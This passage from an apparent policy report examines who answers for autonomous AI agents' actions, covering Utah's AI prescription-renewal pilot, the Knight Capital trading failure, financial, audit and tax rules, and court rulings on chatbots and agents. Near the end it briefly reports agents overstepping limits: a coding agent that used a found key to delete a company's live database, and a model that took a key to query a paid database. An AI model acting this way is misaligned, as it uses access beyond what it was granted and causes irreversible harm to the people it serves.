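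The officials' answer is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it no longer applies after that, when doctors stop approving renewals in advance.

One argument in the AI office's memorandum does apply to the later phases. It compares Doctronic with how patients actually renew prescriptions, which often involves less care than the board's letter implies. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. Failing to take prescribed medicine is also dangerous, and the office cites an estimate that links it to about 125,000 American deaths a year.

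This comparison weakens the claim that a refill is safe only after a careful medical reassessment. It has limits, which the office mostly admits. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and a full medical record is most useful for long-term illness. The figure of 125,000 deaths covers every reason people don't take their medicine. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions, but that includes patients who can't afford them, whom a chatbot that renews prescriptions can't help. About three months into the trial, the state said it had no "robust evidence" of benefits yet.

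Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, takes a position between the two sides. The trial deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", she wrote in JAMA Health Forum, as quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But she criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation, which the state has since begun to address. She also worries that doctors will lose an opportunity to bring patients in for check-ups, as they often do when a prescription is expiring, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She was also concerned that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for errors. The AI office has proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer, and the company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

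Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine, accept that automated refills can help. Earlier refill programmes improved adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, according to excerpts in *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, a post on the doctor's blog Guts and Growth. But Gerke, Parikh and Cohen object to autonomous renewal for drugs that need frequent dose changes and for patients whose condition could change quickly. They also fear that renewals with no set end point would remove the conversations in which a doctor and patient agree to stop a drug.

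Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supports suspension and would go further than most of these critics. It wants every renewal to remain attributable to a licensed clinician who "meaningfully reviews" the patient's circumstances. It also asks for records of when doctors step in, override the system or reject its output, because a doctor's nominal connection to a system doesn't prove that anyone is overseeing it. The five-month results provide a rough version of these records for phase one. In phase three, doctors would never see most renewals, so no such record could satisfy Public Citizen.

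### Before the patient gets the medicine, or after

The state, Doctronic and the critics all want doctors involved and accept that some cases need a human decision. They disagree about whether a doctor can review a renewal afterwards instead of approving it beforehand, since the patient may collect the medicine within the hour.

Suppose each of the 1,000 patients in phase two makes one request and the system performs as it did in the first five months. It would send 720 renewals to pharmacies. In about 65 of these, the first doctor to review them would want more information, and in about 22 a second doctor would not be satisfied either. Those prescriptions wait during phase one, but in phase two patients could already have the medicine. State officials told the board that the review would come "soon after" the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline.

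For many drugs, a prompt review after the renewal is probably good enough. The woman has taken the same dose of lisinopril for three years. If a doctor finds a problem the next morning, she may have taken one more tablet, but most of the possible harm would come over the next 90 days. The doctor can phone her and tell the pharmacy to cancel any remaining refills. Making her wait for a review before the renewal could be worse if she has run out of tablets.

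Blood thinners are different because, as Smith points out, they can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. Such a patient could be seriously harmed before anyone reads the file. The AI office has proposed that the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding and recent or planned procedures before each renewal, and that any "yes" go to a doctor. The proposal would also limit the first supply to 30 days and require a doctor's visit at about day 90. These are sensible precautions, though the questions work only if patients notice the signs and report them.

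Phase three is harder to defend on safety grounds. Doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals, once a month, so a patient might finish a 30-day supply before a doctor checked the renewal. The sample would include only one or two of the 22 doubtful renewals in the example, so the review would do almost nothing for the individual patient. Someone could reasonably accept phase two for lisinopril but reject phase three.

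In both later phases, the pharmacist would normally be the only professional to see a renewal before the patient gets the medicine. The AI label gives pharmacists a reason to check the renewal more carefully. But they would usually have no more information about the woman's kidneys than the chatbot has, and a busy pharmacist has little time to investigate.

The state could keep the later phases but make them safer. Doctors could keep approving blood thinners and other high-risk drugs in advance, and review everything else within one working day. The state could also move each class of drug into phase two separately, once doctors had reviewed enough cases in that class. Hooper Lundy mistakenly described phase one as covering 250 prescriptions per class, which would have been a better rule than the one Utah signed.

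### Whether federal law allows it

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen argue that the system is probably a medical device, which would normally need FDA authorisation before use, even in a trial. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches the same conclusion from the FDA's guidance. He adds that Utah and Doctronic see prescribing as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot, but it hasn't stopped the trial.

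A second federal rule bears more directly on the move to phase two. Pharmacies may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law", and a refill needs the prescriber's authorisation. Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a legal refill therefore probably requires a human clinician to take part in the decision. Phase one arguably meets this requirement, because a licensed doctor approves every renewal. In phase two the prescription might still carry a doctor's name, but that doctor would not have made any decision about the renewal before the pharmacy dispensed the drug. Utah's promise not to discipline the named prescriber wouldn't bind a federal court.

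### Bills and trials elsewhere

A bill in Congress would remove this obstacle by letting AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. It had not left committee by April 2026. Bressman reads the bill as a sign that the law is unsettled at best, since its sponsors would have little reason to propose it if AI prescribing were clearly legal. He would prefer to license clinical AI much as states license doctors, with national standards, tests before it treats patients, and monitoring afterwards.

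Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports wider use of AI. Its founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir. Adam Meier, the institute's director of health policy, says opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' fears for their incomes. Doctors do earn money from the visits that renewals prompt, but Doctronic has a financial interest too. The concerns about flecainide were also sound enough for Utah's own AI office to act on them.

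Utah has made a second agreement, with Legion Health. Texas and Wyoming also have programmes that waive rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. Pavelle has also suggested that within about two years AI could prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections. Those would be new prescriptions, which the Utah trial does not test.

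## How do finance, audit and tax rules treat systems that act?

For decades, software has placed orders on stock exchanges without a person's approval. When a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares, its broker's software may split the order into hundreds of smaller ones and send them to several exchanges. No American rule requires a person to approve each order, but the broker must have automatic limits that can block an order before it is sent. Audit and tax rules still depend on a person who reviews the work and takes responsibility for it by name.

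### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that can send orders straight to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or with their own money.

Before sending orders, their systems must block any that would push a customer, or the whole firm, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong. The rule, which the exchange operator Nasdaq reproduces, adds that surveillance staff must receive "immediate post-trade execution reports", so people look at the trades only after the software has made them.

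The limits must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through a broker can't raise its own limit. According to a National Law Review article on the SEC staff's advice, brokers may use another company's risk software only if they keep exclusive control and look into the product themselves instead of relying on the vendor's claims.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body, oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* includes questions for brokers about how they use test results in that certification and whether software automatically reverses temporary limit increases. A trader may need a higher limit for one large deal, and the increase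 can easily become permanent if nobody remembers to reverse it.

The chief executive certifies the limits but doesn't approve individual orders, whereas a lawyer's signature vouches for a particular brief. FINRA also points brokers to a rule requiring people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register with it, while no bar association licenses the people who build legal agents.

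### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its systems sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The system was an order router, which filled customers' orders by sending smaller orders to exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once an order was filled. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

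Starting on July 27, a technician copied the new code onto the router's servers in stages but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

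When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

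Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but they didn't stop the trading. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

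Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm.

### Which control would have stopped it

Several ordinary controls could have prevented the loss or reduced it, at different times:

| When | Missing control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retesting Power Peg after moving its counter | Shows that the function no longer knows when to stop |
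| July 27 to 31, 2012 | A second technician checking each server | Finds the missed server before any order reaches it |
| August 1, 8:01 to 9:30 | A procedure that treats the error emails as alerts | Gives staff up to 89 minutes to find the fault |
| August 1, from 9:30 | Automatic limits on what the router can send | Stops the orders early, whatever the cause |
| After the first bad trades | A written instruction to disconnect the router | Shortens the 45 minutes |

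Having a second technician check the installation would have been the cheapest fix, and the SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" could have averted the event. But that check protects only against a botched installation, while an automatic limit would also have protected against a fault nobody had imagined.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares landed, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that pace, enforcing the limit would have blocked further orders within about a second. The real pace was surely uneven, and the account held other positions too, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in about a minute and a half at the average pace.

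Knight did enforce a different limit, which stopped the router from trading at prices more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market. The limit didn't apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened. It would have helped little anyway, since millions of reasonably priced trades can still ruin a broker.

In an earlier accident, in October 2011, Knight left test data in a trading system after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without considering whether others could also send bad orders.

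The annual certification did not help either. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required a statement that its controls did comply. The chief executive hadn't noticed this drafting error, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar one. Better wording would have changed little, because an executive who certifies a system relies on other people's tests, and none of Knight's reviews had considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

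### What FINRA says about AI agents

Unlike Knight's router, which followed fixed instructions, one of them wrong, an AI agent can choose its own steps. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) gives this as the main reason for concern. FINRA warns that agents may act without human validation and approval or exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and that a long chain of reasoning can make the result hard to trace.

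The report suggests that brokers consider where to put a person in the process and how to restrict and track an agent's actions. For generative AI in general, it suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used and when. A version record would help a firm work out whether an error began with an update. FINRA says that the report creates no new requirements.

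In January 2026, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described six types of agent that FINRA's member brokerages were beginning to explore. One type, "trade execution agents", can analyse the market, devise a strategy and carry it out, with varying amounts of human oversight.

FINRA's report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026, is more cautious. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing customer accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A broker that followed the last suggestion could not use an agent to execute trades. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

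The financial industry keeps AI agents away from its trading systems, even though its algorithms send millions of orders. A firm can test a conventional algorithm against years of market data, and the algorithm will usually respond to the same data in the same way. An agent is harder to test because it may plan the same task differently each time.

Order limits also leave out much of what a broker owes its customers. Suppose an agent advises a retired teacher and has her standing permission to carry out its recommendations. It sells $40,000 of her bonds and buys shares in a biotech company that has no products yet. The price is fair, the order is small, and she has the money, so the trade passes every financial check in the market access rule, but it may still be terrible advice. A separate SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers' recommendations to be in the customer's best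 interest, which a price limit can't test.

FINRA treats judgments of this kind differently. In the same 2027 report, it highlights having a principal, a licensed supervisor, approve every customer's purchase of certain private credit funds in advance. These funds lend to companies, and investors often can't get their money out quickly. Such purchases are far less common than stock market orders, so a person can realistically look at each one.

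For ordinary trades, FINRA's supervision rule is a useful model for other professions. Rule 3110 requires a principal to review all of a firm's securities transactions, which sounds as impractical as the California bar's instruction to approve "all outputs". But the rule's official notes let a firm meet this duty with a risk-based system that focuses on the most likely violations, without reviewing every trade in detail. The California bar could resolve the tension in its own guidance by adding a similar note.

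### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, has said it doesn't intend to write AI-specific rules. It relies instead on two existing sets of rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes a named person accountable for each important area of a firm. The FCA can punish that person if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

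Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that senior managers don't have to do everything themselves. But these managers can already be punished when technology that other people built fails. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which shares responsibility for the regime, fined a former chief information officer of TSB Bank more than £81,000. He had not taken reasonable steps to supervise an outside supplier before a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

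What counts as reasonable steps for an AI agent is less clear. Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA said in June that it would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year (FOW, 2026).

The FCA also asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to review how AI could change retail finance. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), predicts that AI will start transactions and carry out decisions "within agreed parameters". That resembles the market access rule, under which people set limits and software acts within them. But Mills writes in the foreword that "full autonomy seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework". The senior managers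 regime will stay as it is, though A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

An American chief executive has to sign the certification every year, even if nothing has gone wrong, while a manager under the British regime may not have to justify the steps they took until something does. If a bank's AI agent pays insurance claims, the responsible manager is better placed under the British regime if they kept a record of the agent's limits, the test results and the people who reviewed its mistakes. The regime is less helpful to a manager who wants to know beforehand whether those steps are enough.

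### When an agent posts to the ledger

Auditors check whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. The accounting firm signs the audit report and must disclose in a public filing which partner led the audit.

Under the PCAOB's standard AS 1201, that partner is responsible for supervising the audit. The partner, or other senior members of the team, must tell staff what to do, review their work and have them report significant problems. The review must establish whether staff did and recorded the work, whether it achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusions. How closely the partner must supervise depends on the risk of a serious misstatement, the type of work and the ability of the person doing it. A simple comparison of invoices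 and payments may therefore need less review than an estimate of how many customers will never pay.

The standard was written for teams of people, and so was the PCAOB's documentation standard, which requires the file to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. If an audit firm's agent tests 5,000 invoices, the file could name the agent and its version, but a person should still appear as the reviewer. In July 2024, PCAOB staff reported that the audit firms they spoke to mainly used generative AI for administration and research and kept people responsible for the results. Those findings offer little evidence about agents that carry out a whole audit test.

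An agent that posts entries to a ledger is more likely to belong to the company than to its auditor. The company's management is then responsible for the agent and the controls around it, and the auditor has to decide whether the accounts are reliable. Suppose the agent records an $80,000 roof repair as new equipment. If the company spreads the cost of equipment over ten years, this year's expenses will include only $8,000 of the repair, and profit will be $72,000 too high. A spending limit or a comparison with the bank statement wouldn't reveal the error, because the amount matches the invoice and the ledger balances. To catch it, someone has to know what work the builder did on the roof.

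Auditors also have to test a company's journal entries for signs of fraud, including entries by people who don't usually make them. An agent that posts through the finance director's account would hide that sign. If the agent had its own login, the auditor could pull out all its entries and examine them together.

SEC independence rules generally bar auditors from keeping the books of companies they audit, because the auditors would be checking their own work. An audit firm's AI agent therefore should not post entries to an audit client's ledger, even if a partner reviews and approves every entry.

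### When an agent files a tax return

Circular 230 contains the US Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and other licensed tax professionals who deal with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for clients. Since a 2014 court decision, the IRS has been unable to apply it to unlicensed return preparers. Under section 10.22, a professional must use due diligence in preparing, approving and filing returns. The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility enforces the Circular and issued guidance on AI in 2026. The guidance can explain the regulations but can't amend them, so the duty of diligence still comes from section 10.22.

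Under the same section, professionals who rely on another person's work are presumed to have been diligent if they used reasonable care in "engaging, supervising, training, and evaluating" that person. As with the lawyers' rule on nonlawyer assistance, the word "person" makes it doubtful that the presumption covers software. A tax preparer who lets an agent complete returns would be unwise to rely on it, even after testing the agent thoroughly.

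Circular 230 also lets preparers rely in good faith on what clients tell them without checking it. But they can't ignore the implications of information they receive, and they must ask questions if it seems wrong, inconsistent or incomplete. Suppose a client claims a year of business driving but uploads a receipt showing that she sold her only car in February. An AI agent might enter both facts correctly on different forms. The preparer received the receipt, so saying that only the agent had read it would be a weak excuse.

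Existing rules normally require a professional to get a client's signed authorisation, on Form 8879, before filing the client's tax return electronically. The client declares under penalty of perjury that they have examined the return. The return must also identify the paid preparer with primary responsibility for its accuracy. An AI agent could submit the return after these steps, but an agent that prepared and filed a return without stopping for them would break the rules even if every figure was right.

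As at Garfield.Law, the client's approval catches only some errors. Most people can confirm their wages, but few would notice if the return treated a roof repair as equipment, so the preparer has to catch that mistake. An amended return can usually correct it later, with interest on any unpaid tax, but some tax choices can be made only on a return filed on time.

### How far the trading model carries over

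Limits work in trading because a few numbers measure much of the risk. Before an order goes out, software can compare its price with the market price and add up what the firm already owes. The accounting firm's weekly limit for each supplier works in much the same way.

Fixed conditions can also limit some risks outside finance. Examples are Utah's list of permitted drugs and a block on moving court deadlines without the other side's written agreement. Software can check that every case cited in a brief exists.

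But none of these conditions can establish that the professional judgment is sound. A prescription renewal can be for a listed drug at the usual dose and still harm a patient whose kidneys are failing, and a brief can cite only real cases and still make a losing argument. A firm could test its agent on old cases to measure how often it gets such questions wrong, and refuse to use it above a certain error rate. That would help the firm choose an agent, but unlike a price limit, which can block a particular order, a 2% error rate doesn't show which two briefs in a hundred are bad.

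Trading limits keep bad trades small enough for the broker to survive, but they don't show that a trade is wise, either. The broker can offset its losses with its gains. Relying on limits is harder to defend when the harm falls on one client or patient. A law firm with 1,000 cases may be able to withstand losing one through an agent's mistake, but the client has no other cases to offset the loss.

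The engineering lessons from trading carry over better than the permission for systems to act alone. An agent's limits should sit in separate software that it can't change, cover totals as well as single actions, and stop the agent without waiting for someone to notice a problem. The firm should test them again after every update. In a tax practice, such controls could let an agent file hundreds of returns overnight while blocking any that lacked the client's authorisation, but a preparer would still have to decide beforehand whether the work on the roof counted as a repair.

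## Who answers for an agent's mistake?

If an AI agent files a tax return that lists a roof repair as equipment, the client can complain to the preparer's regulator, sue the preparer's firm, or try to sue the company that sold the agent. Each option is directed at a different party and judged by a different test, so one mistake can cost the firm money without affecting the preparer's licence.

### Five kinds of accountability

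| Kind | Whom it reaches | What the other side must prove | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | The licensed professional | A breach of a conduct rule, often without any harm to a client | Reprimand, suspension or loss of licence |
| Negligence | The professional, the firm, sometimes the vendor | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a loss that followed from it | Compensation |
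| Employer's liability | The firm | An employee committed a legal wrong while doing their job | Compensation, even if the firm itself was careful |
| Product liability | The maker, sometimes the seller | A defect that caused harm, usually without proof of carelessness | Compensation, mostly for physical harm |
| Contract | Whoever made the promise | A broken promise and a loss | Compensation, up to any cap in the contract |

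An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into the third row. Software can't commit a legal wrong, so the client has to show that an employee was careless, such as the person who approved the payment. If no employee was, the client must show that the firm itself was careless, perhaps because it let the agent change bank details without a check. A firm that replaces a paralegal with an agent could become harder to sue for the same mistake, unless courts decide to treat the agent like staff.

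American courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses under product liability law. That rules out most product liability claims against the vendor when an agent misses a deadline or misdirects a payment. A patient injured by a wrong prescription would have a better chance.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It mainly holds manufacturers liable, along with importers and sellers when claimants can't pursue the manufacturer. A company that uses the software becomes liable only if it substantially modifies the software. *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, a page by the vendor Insure Your Agent, overstates the directive when it warns that companies that merely deploy an AI system are liable too.

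The professional or the firm is usually the easiest to hold responsible because the client hired them. A lawyer owes a client a duty of care from the moment she takes the case, and buying software doesn't transfer that duty to a vendor the client has never dealt with. The firm also chose the agent, decided what it could do, and keeps the savings from using it.

Vendors may sometimes be liable, though. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California held in 2024 that a company whose software screened job applicants could be directly liable for discrimination because it was acting as the employers' agent. The ruling was an early one under employment law, and it doesn't show that a client could sue a legal AI vendor for malpractice.

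### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a policy page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

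Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

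DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may effectively be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable no matter how careful the companies were. *Moffatt* is weak support for that, because the tribunal applied the ordinary test of reasonable care. The tribunal did not say how much care would have been enough, and Air Canada offered no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline with good test records could have argued that it had taken reasonable care.

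The decision also has little authority. Hedley (2024), writing to other legal scholars five days later in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". In addition, the chatbot only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the tickets.

### Rulings from 2026

In a German case closer to professional practice, two doctors run a beauty-treatment company called Aesthetify, whose chatbot allegedly told consumers that they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible as managing directors, regardless of the data behind the chatbot, and ordered an end to the false claims. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The injury firm whose intake agent promised a caller $50,000 would have trouble distinguishing its case from this one, although the German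 claim came from a consumer organisation seeking to stop the statements, not an injured patient. DLA Piper knew of no similar American ruling as of June.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in the same month another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that "users can check for themselves". That argument would be stronger for a vendor that sells to lawyers or doctors, whose job includes checking.

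The most relevant American decision on an agent that acts is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, from August 4, 2026. Perplexity's web browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had refused to allow this and sued under the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order against Perplexity. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, because the requests come from the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers.

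FindLaw reports that the court also said it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that Amazon asked the full court for a rehearing on August 18. A decision in the vendor's favour can leave the user more exposed to liability. If a law firm's agent took a digital key and used it to query a paid database, as one Claude model did, the same reasoning might mean that the lawyer was the person who accessed the database, and her best defence would be that she never intended to.

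### Contracts that nobody read

American law has recognised contracts made by software for more than 25 years. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to a record without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters' comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results.

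Congress enacted a similar rule in 2000 in the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter of the U.S. Code. It protects a contract made through an electronic agent as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

So the injury firm can't escape its engagement letter merely by showing that no lawyer read it. Whether the letter created a contract still depends on ordinary contract law.

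The model law lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel if the system gave no chance to correct the error and the customer acts promptly, returns the goods and has gained nothing from them. The software's owner has no such right. When the software makes the error, the general law of mistake usually applies, and it tends to help the owner only if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or enforcement would be grossly unfair. An owner whose agent agrees to pay $9,000 for a $900 job might therefore avoid paying, but probably not if the agent had agreed to $1,000.

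In 1999 the drafters imagined programs that would "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition. UNCITRAL, a United Nations body, has since written a model law for AI systems. Its *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) separates attribution, which identifies the person behind an action, from liability, which determines the legal consequences. People often merge the two. The guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output. An optional article would let the business disavow some outputs it could not reasonably have anticipated. A country that adopted the article would give agents' users a defence that American statutes don't spell out.

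### California's limit on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on January 1, 2026. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of others. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

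The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". AB 316 removes one defense but creates no new claim, so a client must still prove negligence, breach of contract or some other wrong. It applies only to actions in which a plaintiff alleges harm, so it probably doesn't cover bar discipline.

The banned argument differs less from the permitted ones than it seems to. The injury firm may not argue that its agent decided by itself to promise $50,000, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen the promise because the agent had handled 2,000 test conversations without promising anyone money. If courts accepted that too readily, firms could again use an agent's autonomy as an excuse, since a more autonomous agent can produce more surprises. Negligence law partly addresses this problem, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a misleading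 promise from an intake agent surely is. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may go further and treat unexpected AI conduct as evidence of poor safeguards.

### Reasonable care when nobody reviewed the action

None of these rulings settles how much care a professional must take with an agent that acts without review. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (June 2026) called responsibility for agents' harm to consumers "wide open". The sanctions against lawyers for invented citations involved papers that a lawyer had signed, so the judge could ask whether the signer had checked them. It is hard to know whether any disciplinary body has dealt with an agent's unreviewed action, because many complaints end without a published decision.

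Courts will probably start from ordinary negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. This resembles the earlier formula for when a human check is worthwhile. On that reasoning, a firm can defend not reviewing every $300 payment, but not letting an agent move court deadlines without review. However, courts use Hand's formula loosely, and in malpractice cases they usually ask what a competent member of the profession would have done. So few firms use agents that there is little established practice for courts to use as a comparison.

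Lawyers on both sides would probably argue about five things:

- **Choice of tool.** A firm should know that the agent suits the job, but a good reputation proves little after the next update.
- **Limits.** The firm controls these completely, and they work even when nobody is watching.
- **Testing.** Records of tests on realistic cases, repeated after updates, would supply the kind of evidence that Air Canada never offered.
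- **Monitoring.** A firm that never reads its agent's logs is no better placed than Knight Capital was with its unread warning emails.
- **Speed of correction.** A quick phone call can't erase earlier carelessness, but it can shrink the loss.

The limits placed on an agent should count for most in deciding who answers for its mistake. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 the agent ran into a problem with its login details, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage that held the company's live database. A court would learn more about carelessness by asking why the agent had access to such a powerful key than by asking why the agent used it.

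A recorded human approval should count for less than firms will want it to, because someone can click "approve" with little or no review.

### The moral crumple zone

The person who made that click can still get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

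Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel led operators to think that an open valve had closed. On the Air France flight, the autopilot switched off in bad weather, and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. In both cases, much of the blame fell on the operators. They did make mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them drew attention away from the design that had made those mistakes likely.

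The opposite worry is that nobody will be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, arguing that makers and users can't fairly be held responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they can't predict. In practice, the gap may arise because the user blames the vendor, the vendor blames the firm's settings, and the client can't afford to sue both.

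A common reply to both worries is to assign responsibility in advance. A professional who knows she will be held responsible for the agent's errors has a reason to demand activity logs, spending limits and notice of updates, and vendors who want her business have a reason to supply them. This is a good reason to make the firm responsible, because the firm buys the software. But it gives little reason to blame the employee who approves the agent's actions, since that employee typically chose neither the tool nor how many actions to review. Strong incentives also don't guarantee good controls. Knight Capital, for example, left its router without a working limit even though its own money was at risk.

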